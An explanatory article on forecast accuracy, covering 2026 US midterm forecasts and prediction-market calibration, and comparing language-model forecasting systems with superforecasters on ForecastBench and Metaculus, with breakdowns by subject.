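The direction of the shared error is hard to predict. In 2020 the polls overstated the Democratic lead, which Fisher (2026), in *US midterms 2026*, puts at about 7 points in the average poll and 3 in the result. On election day in 2026, Focaldata's *US midterm elections 2026* argued that the misses of 2016, 2020 and 2024 formed a pattern, because Republicans who distrust institutions are less likely to answer surveys. In that day's election, however, the polls understated the Democrats. Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, compared the final polls of five organisations in six close Senate races. Their average errors on the lead ranged from 2.1 to 7.15 points, and every miss of more than 5 points understated the Democrats.

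### Forecasts of the 2026 midterms

Americans elected the whole House and about a third of the Senate on 3 November 2026. The table gives the final chances of Democratic majorities. Morris, one of the competitors, compiled most of the figures in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (2026). Focaldata, a polling company not in Morris's list, published its own. Polymarket is a prediction market like Kalshi, and the others are forecasting teams. For VoteHub and Decision Desk HQ, Morris gives only a range of Brier scores on the Senate, which implies a chance between 52% and 64%.

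| Forecaster or market | Democrats win the House | Democrats win the Senate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Focaldata | 99% | 67% |
| FiftyPlusOne | 98% | 79% |
| Silver Bulletin | 96% | 82% |
| Polymarket | 94.5% | 76% |
| Kalshi | 94% | 75.5% |
| The Economist | 92–93% | about 50% |
| Split Ticket | 92–93% | – |
| VoteHub | 89% | 52–64% |
| Decision Desk HQ | 84% | 52–64% |

The Democrats won both chambers comfortably. By 4 December they had 260 House seats, with 218 needed for control and two races still undecided (Lee, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*, 2026). They took the Senate 56 seats to 44 (Deccan Chronicle, *Peltola Flips Alaska Senate Seat, Giving Democrats 56-44 Majority*, 2026).

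Morris ranks FiftyPlusOne first on control of the House, with a Brier score of 0.0003 against 0.026 for Decision Desk HQ. But after a single event, the best score always goes to whoever was most confident of what happened. Someone who had said 100% would have beaten them all. (Morris also writes that perfectly calibrated forecasts would score 0, which is true only of forecasts that are certain and always right.)

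If the Democrats' true chance of winning the House was 84%, a forecaster who said 98% still had an 84% chance of scoring better than one who said 84%. The Democrats' win is very weak evidence for the 98% forecast, favouring it by a ratio of only 98 to 84. A loss would have been far more informative. On the Brier score, the 98% forecaster would fall as far behind the other after one Democratic loss as they would pull ahead after about ten wins.

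Before Hillary Clinton lost the 2016 election, *HuffPost* gave her about a 98% chance of winning, and the Princeton Election Consortium was even more confident. *Accurate Prediction of Electoral Outcomes* (2017) reports that its scoring heavily penalised both for probabilities close to 100%. Silver's site at the time, FiveThirtyEight, gave Clinton about 71%. *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2017) criticises admirers for praising Silver both when his favourites won in 2008 and 2012 and when his favourite lost in 2016, and questions whether his analysis could ever be incorrect. One election can't refute a 71% forecast, but a long record of such forecasts can, if the favourites win only half the time or almost always.

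Judging election forecasters by their results would take a very long record. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, imagine a series of independent presidential elections in which the true chance of a given result is always 89%. A forecaster who always says 89% would need seven elections, or 28 years, to have a 95% chance of a better record than a rival who always says 50%. Against a rival who always says 85%, it would take 2,588 years.

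Scoring an election forecast every day doesn't increase the number of outcomes it is tested against. Morris reports that FiftyPlusOne's forecasts of control of the House and Senate both beat Kalshi's on all 95 days from August to the election. All of these comparisons depend on the same two results.

### Seats that err together

Forecasts for individual seats give a better test because they range from nearly 0% to nearly 100%, so scorers can check whether candidates given a 90% chance win more often than those given 60%. The New York Times scored forecasts of individual races in 2026. According to a quotation in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), it found that prediction markets did no better than election forecasts for most of the campaign but did better as election day approached. FiftyPlusOne ranked first over the whole campaign, according to Morris (2026)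 in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster*.

But the seats aren't separate tests. The Cook Political Report, which rates how close races are, listed six Senate contests as toss-ups. Focaldata gave the Democrats a 75% chance in Maine, 62% in both Texas and Ohio, and between 38% and 45% in Kansas, Iowa and Alaska. The Democrats won all six. If the races had been independent, the chance of that would have been about 2% on Focaldata's figures. Much of the error came from polls that understated the Democrats in several states at once, so Kansas, Iowa and Alaska shouldn't be counted as three separate failures.

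Focaldata's simulations allowed for a national polling error, but apparently not a large enough one. Its 90% range for the House was 225 to 251 Democratic seats, and the Democrats won at least 260. The forecast therefore looks excellent at predicting who would control the House, but too confident about the size of the majority.

Grimmer and colleagues give a formula for how much information correlated seats provide. Suppose someone predicts the winner in N seats in each of T elections. Let σ² be the variance of a single prediction's success or failure, and ρ the correlation between successes in any two seats in the same election. The variance of the forecaster's measured accuracy is then

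σ²(1 − ρ)/(N × T) + σ²ρ/T

Forecast errors for seats in the same election are correlated, so N seats provide only as much information about calibration as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent seats, where ρ is the correlation between any two seats' errors. With an illustrative correlation of 0.1, the 435 House seats are equivalent to about ten independent ones, and adding more seats could never raise that number above ten. Only more elections can reduce the remaining uncertainty. Most House seats are also safe for one party, so predicting them correctly is little evidence of a forecaster's skill.

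### Election models that call common results nearly impossible

One election result can discredit a forecast that gave it almost no chance, though it can't show whether 84% or 98% was closer to the true probability. Ebanks, Katz and King (2023), in *If a Statistical Model Predicts That Common Events Should Occur Only Once*, found that the standard statistical models of congressional elections regularly give almost no chance to results that then occur. Events that should happen once in 10,000 elections under these models happen almost every year, and some that should happen once in a trillion trillion elections have happened.

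The standard model predicts the Democratic share of the vote in each district from factors such as the previous result, whether the incumbent is running, and whether it is a midterm year. It accounts for lasting differences between districts and assumes that the remaining errors are independent and follow a normal, bell-shaped curve.

A model that treats district errors as independent understates the uncertainty in the national total. Independent errors mostly cancel out across hundreds of districts, but real campaigns often move most districts in the same direction. In 1994, for example, a national Republican campaign seems to have shifted districts across the country by roughly the same amount. Ebanks and colleagues therefore add a random national swing that affects every district in a given year.

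Ebanks and colleagues also replace the normal (bell) curve, under which big surprises in a single district are almost impossible. The Republican Tom DeLay regularly won the 22nd district of Texas by 35 points or more. During the 2006 campaign, prosecutors indicted him and he resigned, too late for his party to replace him on the ballot, and a Democrat won the seat. A result at least five standard deviations above the prediction has a chance of about 1 in 3.5 million on a normal curve, but about 1 in 950 on a curve with the same standard deviation and fatter tails (a Student t with four degrees of freedom). Ebanks and colleagues use a fat-tailed curve of this general type, limited to vote shares between 0% and 100%.

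Their curve also puts more probability close to the predicted result than a normal one does, so they can hedge less on ordinary races while still allowing for a disaster like DeLay's. Ebanks and colleagues report that the model was well calibrated in tests on 14,710 district elections from 1954 to 2020, predicting results that had not been used to fit it. They used it for a public forecast in 2026 that gave the Republicans a 5% chance of winning the House, which they compared to rolling a 20 on a twenty-sided die (Ebanks 2026, *How to Prompt an Election Forecast from Scratch*).

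### Market prices on politics and weather

Traders on prediction markets have tended to make the opposite mistake about politics. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 353 million trades in 429,000 yes-or-no contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, up to the end of 2025. A winning contract pays a dollar, so people commonly read a price of 70 cents as a 70% chance. Le compared such prices with how often the events happened.

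The method is the recalibration slope, here called b, with an extra number a that captures any general lean towards yes or no:

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the price

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. A slope above 1 again means that prices were too close to 50%. Le excludes prices below 5 cents or above 95 cents, and markets with fewer than ten trades. He sorts the remaining Kalshi trades into 216 groups, using six subjects, nine ranges of time until the contract closes and four trade sizes.

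For political contracts with between two days and a week left, the slope is 1.83. If a is zero, a price of 70 cents then corresponds to a probability of

0.70^1.83 ÷ (0.70^1.83 + 0.30^1.83) ≈ 0.83

The table gives Le's slopes for politics and weather on Kalshi, with the same conversion applied to each.

| Time left | Politics: slope | Politics: 70 cents corresponds to | Weather: slope | Weather: 70 cents corresponds to |
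| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 1 hour | 1.34 | 76% | 0.69 | 64% |
| 1–3 hours | 0.93 | 69% | 0.84 | 67% |
| 3–6 hours | 1.32 | 75% | 0.73 | 65% |
| 6–12 hours | 1.55 | 79% | 0.87 | 68% |
| 12–24 hours | 1.48 | 78% | 0.91 | 68% |
| 24–48 hours | 1.52 | 78% | 0.97 | 69% |
| 2 days–1 week | 1.83 | 83% | 1.20 | 73% |
| 1 week–1 month | 1.83 | 83% | 1.20 | 73% |
| Over 1 month | 1.73 | 81% | 1.37 | 76% |

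Political prices were too close to 50% at every time range but one, an exception Le attributes to an unusual mix of contracts. Weather prices were too extreme within two days and too close to 50% beyond that. A check that doesn't depend on the formula gives a similar result. Across all time ranges, events priced at 75 cents happened about 89% of the time in politics and 69% in weather.

The political finding also holds on Polymarket, where the average slope was 1.45, against 1.61 on Kalshi over the same time ranges. Almost nobody traded weather on Polymarket, so the weather finding comes from Kalshi alone. Many weather contracts last only a day or two, and when Le kept only those open for at least 30 days, the slopes changed substantially. The switch from too extreme to too cautious may come partly from comparing different kinds of contract.

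Prices can be badly calibrated and still be informative. Politics had by far the largest expected calibration error of the six subjects, at 0.117 against 0.016 for weather, but also the best Brier score, at 0.119 against 0.172. Its Brier score was better because political prices better separated the events that happened from those that didn't. Traders knew a good deal about politics, but the prices were not extreme enough to reflect it.

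The excess caution doesn't extend to all social predictions. Sports results depend on what people do, yet sports slopes were between 0.90 and 1.10 within two days of a contract's end. Le suggests that scores and injury reports give sports traders plenty of shared information, while in politics committed partisans trade against each other and keep the price near 50%. For weather, Le guesses that traders overreact to forecasts. The study is descriptive and doesn't test these explanations, but its results make it harder to believe that small, ill-informed bets cause the excess caution in politics. On Kalshi, political trades of more than 100 contracts had a slope of 1.74, against 1.19 for trades of a single contract, though the difference was not reliable on Polymarket.

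A price also reflects many traders' beliefs, and an average of beliefs can be too cautious even if each person is perfectly calibrated. Suppose two people start from even odds, and each receives separate evidence that justifies 70%. Someone with both pieces of evidence should multiply the odds (7/3 × 7/3) and say about 84%, but the average of the two opinions is still 70%. For this reason, Jonathan Baron, Mellers, Tetlock and others recommended in 2014 pushing averaged forecasts away from 50%. Markets don't simply average opinions, so this may explain only some of the caution in their prices.

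Millions of trades also amount to far fewer independent tests. Le's test of trade size in politics, for example, covered only 850 separate events, and a single election can decide many of them. If favourites happened to win in the few elections that attracted most of the trading, prices would look too cautious in hindsight, just as 84% does for the House in 2026. Once Le adjusts for trades that depend on the same event, roughly half the variation in slopes between groups may be noise. The contrast between politics and weather remains after that adjustment, but it is smaller.

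Correcting these market prices would mean moving political ones away from 50% and near-term weather ones towards it. A rule of hedging more on social questions would do the opposite, and a model that copied market prices would reproduce both errors.

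## How well language models now forecast events

A test of forecasting needs questions whose answers the model can't have seen, and the surest way to get them is to ask before anyone knows the answer. For example, asking a language model which party would win the House in 2026 tested its forecasting in October, before the election, but by December it could remember the result or search for it.

Researchers can get results faster with a backtest, which uses questions that have already resolved and models whose training data stop before the outcome. Wang and colleagues did this with their questions about events after 1 July 2026. However, the answers can leak in. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *ForecastBench* that published training cutoffs are only estimates, and that later rounds of training can add newer facts. If the model can search the web, it may also find an article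 written or updated after the outcome. Developers also have a financial interest in good scores, and a fixed set of known answers makes it easier to tune a system until it looks good. Nor can a set of questions be used to backtest newer models that have trained on the period it covers.

In a live test, forecasters submit probabilities before the outcomes are known, so the answers can't leak. But a question about an event a year away takes a year to score, so the early results come mostly from short-term questions.

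### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, has run a live test called ForecastBench since 2024. Every two weeks it issues a new set of questions, currently 500. Half come from data series and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

Software writes the data-series questions from templates. One question is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% over this month's figure. Other series cover armed conflict, the American economy, share prices, temperatures at weather stations and facts tracked on Wikipedia, such as a chess player's rating. Forecasters give a separate probability for each of up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead.

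The market questions come from Polymarket, Manifold, the forecasting site Metaculus and a forecasting programme at the American research organisation RAND. They often concern single events, such as whether a Democrat will win the presidency in 2028, and each needs only one forecast. Karger and colleagues prefer heavily traded questions because these tend to be better written.

The two halves don't correspond to physical and social predictions. The data-series half includes both temperatures and protests, and the market half has included a question about whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

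To set a human benchmark, Karger and colleagues recruited 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. In July 2024, both groups worked on the same 200 questions. Each member of the public answered 20 in an hour. The superforecasters had nine days for their 20, and from about halfway through they could read and discuss one another's forecasts. Karger and colleagues then scored each group's median forecast.

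The superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.096, against 0.121 for the public and 0.122 for the best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of those scores were provisional, because Karger and colleagues scored unresolved market questions by how far each forecast was from the latest market price, which favours anyone who stays close to the market.

The institute has published no newer superforecaster panel, so today's models answer different questions from the ones the humans answered. To compare them, it adjusts for difficulty. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a forum post that recomputes the scores from the institute's public data and code, explains how this works for market questions. With p for the forecast, m for the market price on the day forecasts were due and y for the outcome (1 or 0):

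Adjusted score = (p − y)² − (m − y)²

If a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance, the market price implies 70% and the event happens, the adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05. A negative score means the forecaster did better than the market. Data-series questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from how well forecasters generally did on each one. When it tested the method in simulations with a known true ranking of forecasters, rankings by adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for rankings by plain Brier score.

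### The July 2026 finding

In early July 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander announced in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that AI had caught up with the best human forecasters. He relied partly on conversations at a conference, where one company founder told him that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi. Stories like this are weak evidence because founders whose systems lost money had less reason to mention it.

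Two weeks later, the Forecasting Research Institute replied with *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which names a system from Cassi AI as the best so far. The superforecasters were still ahead of it, but if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a lead at least that large 41% of the time. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was between 14% and 16%. None of these leads is large enough to show that the superforecasters are more accurate, but these results don't rule it out either.

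Cassi's system is also much more elaborate than a chatbot. It splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, filters what it finds and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

On market questions alone, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters. The institute considers this significant because such questions often require judgement about one-off events, while data-series questions suit a program that can look up many figures quickly. AI had already matched the superforecasters on data-series questions in May, and 17 entries ranked above them on a preliminary board for those questions by July.

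By 11 August, Cassi's system led the superforecasters on market questions by just one point on the Brier Index, 76.6 to 75.6. The superforecasters' score is based on only 57 resolved questions, and Dominus gives a 95% interval for their adjusted score, which is about 73 to 80 on the index.

The index isn't comparable from month to month either. To convert adjusted scores, the institute adds back the market's average error on all resolved questions, and that average rose by 37% between April and August. The superforecasters' published score fell from 80.3 to 75.6 over the same period, although they had made no new forecasts.

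The institute itself warned that its comparison with the 2024 panel becomes less reliable over time, and that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It announced a new superforecaster round for fall 2026 but does not appear to have published results from it by early December.

Models have probably reached parity sooner than many people expected. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that, in a survey the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2033.

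### Bots against professionals on Metaculus

Metaculus gives people and bots the same questions at the same time, so the human benchmark is not out of date. The bots are programs that usually gather news, put the question to one or more language models and submit the resulting forecast.

In the spring 2026 season, ten professionals, whom Metaculus chooses for their record on the site, had three days for each of 99 questions. The bots forecast in the last hour and a half. Metaculus kept the professionals' forecasts hidden so that no bot could copy them, though a bot could still look up a betting market on the same event. It picked the ten bots for the team by their results on other questions, which kept luck on the shared ones from deciding who got in. Where b and h are the probabilities that the bot team and the human team gave to what actually happened, the score for a question is

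Head-to-head score = 100 × ln(b/h)

The table gives the average for each season. The latest average comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The last column shows each average as a probability for an outcome that the professionals had given a 70% chance.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Bot team's equivalent of 70% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 63% |
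| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 64% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 59% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 70% |

In the second quarter of 2025, professional forecasters had a large lead over bots in a Metaculus competition with 54 bot-makers. A year later the lead had almost disappeared. In spring 2026, the 95% interval for the gap ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the bots could have been slightly better than the professionals or noticeably worse. The professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. In summer, the gap was far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935).

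Four of the ten professional forecasters individually beat every bot in summer 2026, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, much worse than the ten best bots. Metaculus also runs simple bots that give a model a news summary and a short standard prompt, then average five answers. The best of these came 18th out of 173 in spring. An ordinary user who types a question into a chatbot is using something closer to these simple bots than to the top systems.

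The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest, open to both people and bots. An AI system came third in spring 2026. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer contest, including first. That contest ended in September with AI systems in the top two places (AFP, 2026, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*), the first time an AI had won the Cup.

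Robert de Neufville is a forecaster who works with Preseen, the company behind the third-placed system in spring. A year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, mainly because an AI agent can do in half an hour the research that would take a person a week. One of Preseen's forecasts drew on Ethiopian election results that its agent had read in Amharic. He still compares the Cup to an exhibition match. The FutureEval seasons are better evidence because they use a fixed panel and give both sides the same questions.

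### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment is a company that grew out of Tetlock's team in the forecasting tournament of the 2010s. It sells superforecasters' predictions to governments, charities and companies, so it would lose business if clients came to believe that software was just as good. (Tetlock himself is one of the authors of the ForecastBench paper.)

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published eight days after the institute's announcement, objects that ForecastBench compares improving models with a single human performance from July 2024. This is a good reason to distrust small differences. But the old human benchmark gives the models an unfair advantage only if superforecasters have improved since then or the difficulty adjustment favours AI, and Good Judgment doesn't show either. Metaculus's comparison, which doesn't depend on old forecasts, also found a near-tie. Good Judgment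 cited Metaculus as support because the professionals there had won every season "by a large margin", but the two seasons of 2026 don't fit that description.

The company also says that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating are central to its method. The claim about working alone is overstated, since they could discuss the questions for roughly half of the nine days. But they made only about eight forecasts per question and couldn't revise them as news came in over the following months, so ForecastBench doesn't measure how well they would have done under their usual conditions.

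A commenter on an earlier update, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, made the opposite complaint: the institute was comparing one model with the median of a group of superforecasters, and a group's median usually beats most of its members. That objection is somewhat weaker now that leading systems combine several models.

Good Judgment also argues that some of ForecastBench's market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, are really data questions, because a sports database helps to answer them. Its clients tend to ask about new geopolitical situations with little data. If AI is relatively weak on those, parity on ForecastBench would overstate AI's usefulness to these clients. Good Judgment says that language models haven't matched its superforecasters in client work, but it admits that the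 sample is small.

### Do the models only repeat the market price?

For market questions, ForecastBench gives entrants the market price recorded when the question set was built. The superforecasters had these prices too, and one wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right". Good Judgment points out that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown, and argues that nobody has checked whether the top systems do more than restate the prices.

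Good Judgment also cites a backtest by the Financial Times on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. By Good Judgment's account, an AI system matched the market but did not beat it, and in explaining one forecast the system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Before the rate cut of September 2025, the superforecasters put the probability at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI dipped below 90%. Good Judgment counts this as a success for its forecasters. But as with the forecasts of the House in 2026, a single outcome can't show that 100% was a better judgement than 92%.

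Models forecast much better when they see the market price. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's Brier score on market questions was 0.107 with the price and 0.133 without it. Dominus examined 30 later rounds in which the institute ran its own basic models with and without the price. They typically scored 51.5 on the Brier Index without it, barely better than answering 50% every time, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models typically did worse than the price they were given. However, these models lacked the tools of the leading systems.

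Dominus then tested all 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions. After a correction for multiple tests, 442 were reliably less accurate than the market and none was reliably more accurate. Without the correction, only Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) were significantly more accurate than the market. Dominus argues that the uncorrected test is fair for these two because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute had singled out for its high score on what were presumably many of the same questions.

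The post is too harsh when it says that 442 entries did worse than the price they were given, because its test uses the price on the day forecasts were due. The price supplied with the question was ten days older and less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.084 against 0.077. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 did no better than the older price would have, and about a quarter did better, some perhaps by luck. The newer price is the right standard for entrants with search tools, because they can look it up. The institute told Dominus that it uses the newer price for this reason.

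A forecast that matches the market price may not have been copied from it. Half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, where any competent forecaster would be close to the market price. People who read the same polls also tend to reach similar numbers. Yet one anonymous entry in the top 30 came within half a percentage point of the price on 67% of its forecasts, and several others did so on more than 40%. Their makers haven't published how these systems use prices, so outsiders can't tell whether they copied them.

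The institute had already disclosed much of this. Karger and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the top models had all seen the prices, and the institute publishes a separate leaderboard that excludes models given the prices. Dominus accepts the July finding and objects mainly to how other people use the scores. It would be easy and useful for the leaderboard to show the score for copying the price, as the post proposes, so that readers can see what each system adds.

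### Errors that cancel out in the average

A model can score well overall while being too cautious on one subject and too confident on another. Suppose a model gives an 80% chance to each of 100 political events and 100 weather events. If 90 of the political events and 70 of the weather events happen, the total is 160 of 200, or exactly 80%. The model looks perfectly calibrated, even though its forecasts were ten points too low for politics and ten points too high for weather.

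This problem has little effect on the Brier score. This model scores 0.160, while one that assigned 90% to its political forecasts and 70% to its weather forecasts would score 0.150. On the Brier Index, the scores are 60.0 and 61.3, a difference hardly larger than the one between Cassi's system and the superforecasters on market questions. To know whether to trust the model's 80% on an election, a reader would have to score its political forecasts separately.

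## Whether models' confidence fits the subject of the question

Few researchers publish a model's scores by subject. Three studies give enough detail to be useful, but none was designed to compare physical predictions with social ones, so the comparison relies on tables made for other purposes.

### Claude Opus 4.5 on Kalshi

Nel's 300 Kalshi questions resolved within a 46-day period in October and November 2025. The results by subject cover only Claude Opus 4.5. Of the five models, it is the most useful one to have these results for, because its numbers can mostly be read as probabilities that the answer is yes, unlike GPT-5.2's.

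Claude's forecasts covered the whole probability scale, with 16 to 42 in each tenth, but they were too extreme. Of the 36 events it gave a chance of about 5% on average, seven happened. Of the 20 it gave about 95%, only 14 happened. A recalibration slope fitted to all ten groups is roughly 0.5, which means a forecast of 90% should have been about 75%.

The table compares Claude's Brier score on each subject with the score from always predicting that subject's base rate. "Mentions" are contracts on whether someone will say a particular word, for example in a speech.

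| Subject | Questions | Resolved yes | Claude's Brier score | Base-rate Brier score | Skill score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sports | 83 | 35% | 0.193 | 0.227 | 0.15 |
| Entertainment | 47 | 36% | 0.187 | 0.231 | 0.19 |
| Elections | 24 | 21% | 0.172 | 0.165 | −0.04 |
| Mentions | 19 | 37% | 0.357 | 0.233 | −0.53 |
| Crypto | 11 | 27% | 0.240 | 0.198 | −0.21 |
| Climate and weather | 9 | 33% | 0.229 | 0.222 | −0.03 |
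| Financials | 8 | 13% | 0.203 | 0.109 | −0.86 |
| World | 6 | 50% | 0.262 | 0.250 | −0.05 |
| Economics | 4 | 50% | 0.326 | 0.250 | −0.30 |
| Social | 3 | 67% | 0.011 | 0.222 | 0.95 |

Claude shows no skill on either elections or weather, but its slightly negative skill scores are unreliable. Nobody could have known in September 2025 that exactly three of the nine weather questions would resolve yes, so taking the base rate from the answers themselves makes the baseline look too good, especially in small groups. The usual correction multiplies the baseline's score by n/(n − 1), which raises it to 0.172 for elections, equal to Claude's score, and to 0.250 for weather, slightly worse than Claude's.

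The same calculation weakens one of Nel's main results. Claude was the only model to beat the base rate, with a skill score of 0.057 compared with always predicting 40%. Compared with predicting each subject's own base rate, its skill score is about −0.01 with hindsight and about 0.03 after the correction. Some or all of Claude's small lead could therefore come from knowing, for instance, that Kalshi's election contracts usually resolve no.

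Nel's breakdown leaves out politics (55 questions) and companies (30), but the overall score shows roughly how Claude did on the two together. Its total over all 300 questions was about 68, and the published subjects account for 45.6 of that. The remaining 85 questions must therefore have averaged about 0.265, which is worse than answering 50% every time. Nel counts elections among the subjects on which models do well, but this doesn't show that they do well on politics in general, since Claude did worse on the politics and company questions together than on the election ones.

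### Unsure in the right places?

Claude's accuracy on crypto was the lowest of any subject with more than one question, at four right out of eleven. Nel treats this as a weakness and suggests that calibration gets worse in subjects with more inherent uncertainty. But a Brier score of 0.240 is not that bad for a forecaster who is wrong seven times out of eleven. If Claude's probabilities agreed with its answers, its confidence in the typical wrong answer was at most about 61%. Higher confidence would have pushed the sum of its Brier scores above 2.64 (11 × 0.240), even if it had been certain of the four it got right. Claude didn't know where crypto prices were going, and its confidence was appropriately low.

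On mentions, Claude was right ten times out of nineteen, not much better than chance. Even if it had been completely unsure of its ten correct answers, it must have had at least 69% confidence in its typical wrong answer to score 0.357. Claude therefore hedged hardly enough on mentions, although it hedged heavily on the other social subject it knew little about.

The weather results are harder to interpret. Claude got seven of the nine questions right but still had no skill. It may have given its correct answers about 80% confidence and its two mistakes about 94%, which would make it badly overconfident when wrong. Or it may have given the correct answers only 60% and the mistakes 69%, which would make it mostly underconfident. Both patterns produce a score of 0.229, but they would lead to opposite advice about how a model should talk about the weather. Distinguishing between them would require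 the average confidence for each subject, or the individual forecasts sorted by subject.

### Politics against economics and the environment

In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, a larger test of older models, Lu (2025) gave 12 models 464 Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024. For each question, Lu gave each model up to 30 short news summaries and took the median or mean of its five forecasts. Questions resolved 38 days later on average. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the questions into seven subjects, one of which combines the environment, energy and weather.

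The table gives the Brier scores of six of the models on four of the subjects.

| Model | Politics | Economics | Environment | Healthcare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 0.120 | 0.135 | 0.189 | 0.092 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.128 | 0.174 | 0.244 | 0.082 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.161 | 0.204 | 0.202 | 0.166 |
| GPT-4o | 0.169 | 0.195 | 0.295 | 0.150 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.178 | 0.190 | 0.269 | 0.191 |
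| GPT-4o-mini | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.228 | 0.289 |

Lu writes that all the models did better on politics than on economics, but only 11 of the 12 did. GPT-4o-mini is the exception. The same 11 also did better on politics than on the environment. These are not 11 independent results, because all the models answered the same questions and a few surprising outcomes in one subject would have worsened nearly all their scores at once.

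Lu attributes the weaker scores on economics to language models handling numbers badly, but differences in how often the questions resolve yes could also explain them. Many of the economic questions split one figure into ranges, asking for example whether inflation would be below 2%, between 2% and 3%, or above 3%. Exactly one of three such ranges comes true, so someone who knows nothing and says one-third each time scores 0.222. In a set of political questions of which only one in ten resolves yes, someone who says 10% each time scores 0.09. Raw scores can differ by that much between subjects even when forecasters show no skill, and Lu's subject scores don't adjust for this.

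The environment scores do contain one hint about confidence. Three models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-pro, scored above 0.25 on that subject, so they would have done better by answering 50% to everything. On politics, only GPT-4o-mini did that badly. These models would have gained from hedging more on the subject closest to the physical world. (The figures for o3-pro need care. Its overall score was 0.139, yet six of its seven subject scores are higher than that, most of them much higher, so the two sets of figures can't describe the same forecasts.)

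Healthcare, by contrast, was the best subject for o3, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, although it has only 31 questions. One of them asked whether more than 80% of the influenza samples that American health authorities tested would be influenza A, which is largely a fact about viruses. Since o3 did best on a subject that includes such questions and worst on the environment, physical predictions don't seem to be a natural group for language models.

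Refusals also affected the political scores. The two DeepSeek models gave no answer to nine questions about China and Taiwan. Lu attributes this to censorship in the company's official service. Their political scores therefore omit some of the questions where a user would most want to know how confident the models were.

### ForecastBench by source

The most detailed results come from ForecastBench, whose questions are sorted by source. In *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, the computer scientist Kevin Murphy (2026) tested a system built mainly on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The system searches for evidence in steps, and at each step it rewrites a short record of its current probability estimate, the evidence for and against, and the questions still open. It runs this process five times per question and combines the five forecasts.

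Murphy backtested the system on 400 questions from two rounds in October and November 2025, half of them market questions and half from data series. Each data-series question was scored on up to three dates: one week, one month and three months ahead. For market questions, the system also received the market price, and for data-series questions, it received the base rate for that type of question.

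The table gives its Brier Index on five of the nine sources. Always answering 50% scores 50.

| Source | Questions | Typical question | Brier Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manifold | 44 | Single events on a prediction site | 90.7 |
| Wikipedia | 40 | Will this swimmer still hold the world record? | 83.0 |
| DBnomics | 40 | Will it be warmer at this French weather station than it is now? | 60.8 |
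| FRED | 40 | Will this American interest rate have risen? | 53.2 |
| Yahoo Finance | 40 | Will this share price have risen? | 49.6 |

The weather questions fall in the middle, and the four social sources range from 49.6 to 90.7. So here too, knowing whether a question is physical or social barely helps predict how well a system will do.

A score of 49.6 on share prices is close to the best anyone could do, because share prices move almost at random from week to week. Murphy reports that the system learned to answer about 50%, a clear case of hedging that suits an unpredictable subject. About a third of those questions resolved yes, so a forecaster who said 33% every time would have scored about 53, but would have needed to know beforehand that most of the chosen shares would fall.

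The Wikipedia score comes from the opposite situation. Of the 40 questions, 20 asked whether a vaccine for some disease would appear within three months, and none did. Five asked whether swimmers would keep their world records, and all of them did. Ten asked whether a chess player's rating would rise by at least 1%, and none rose that much. The other five asked whether a chess player would keep or improve their ranking, and four players did so throughout. Murphy gave the system long-run rates for each type of question, such as 0% for vaccines and 99% for swimming records. Someone who submitted only those rates would have scored about 86, slightly better than the system.

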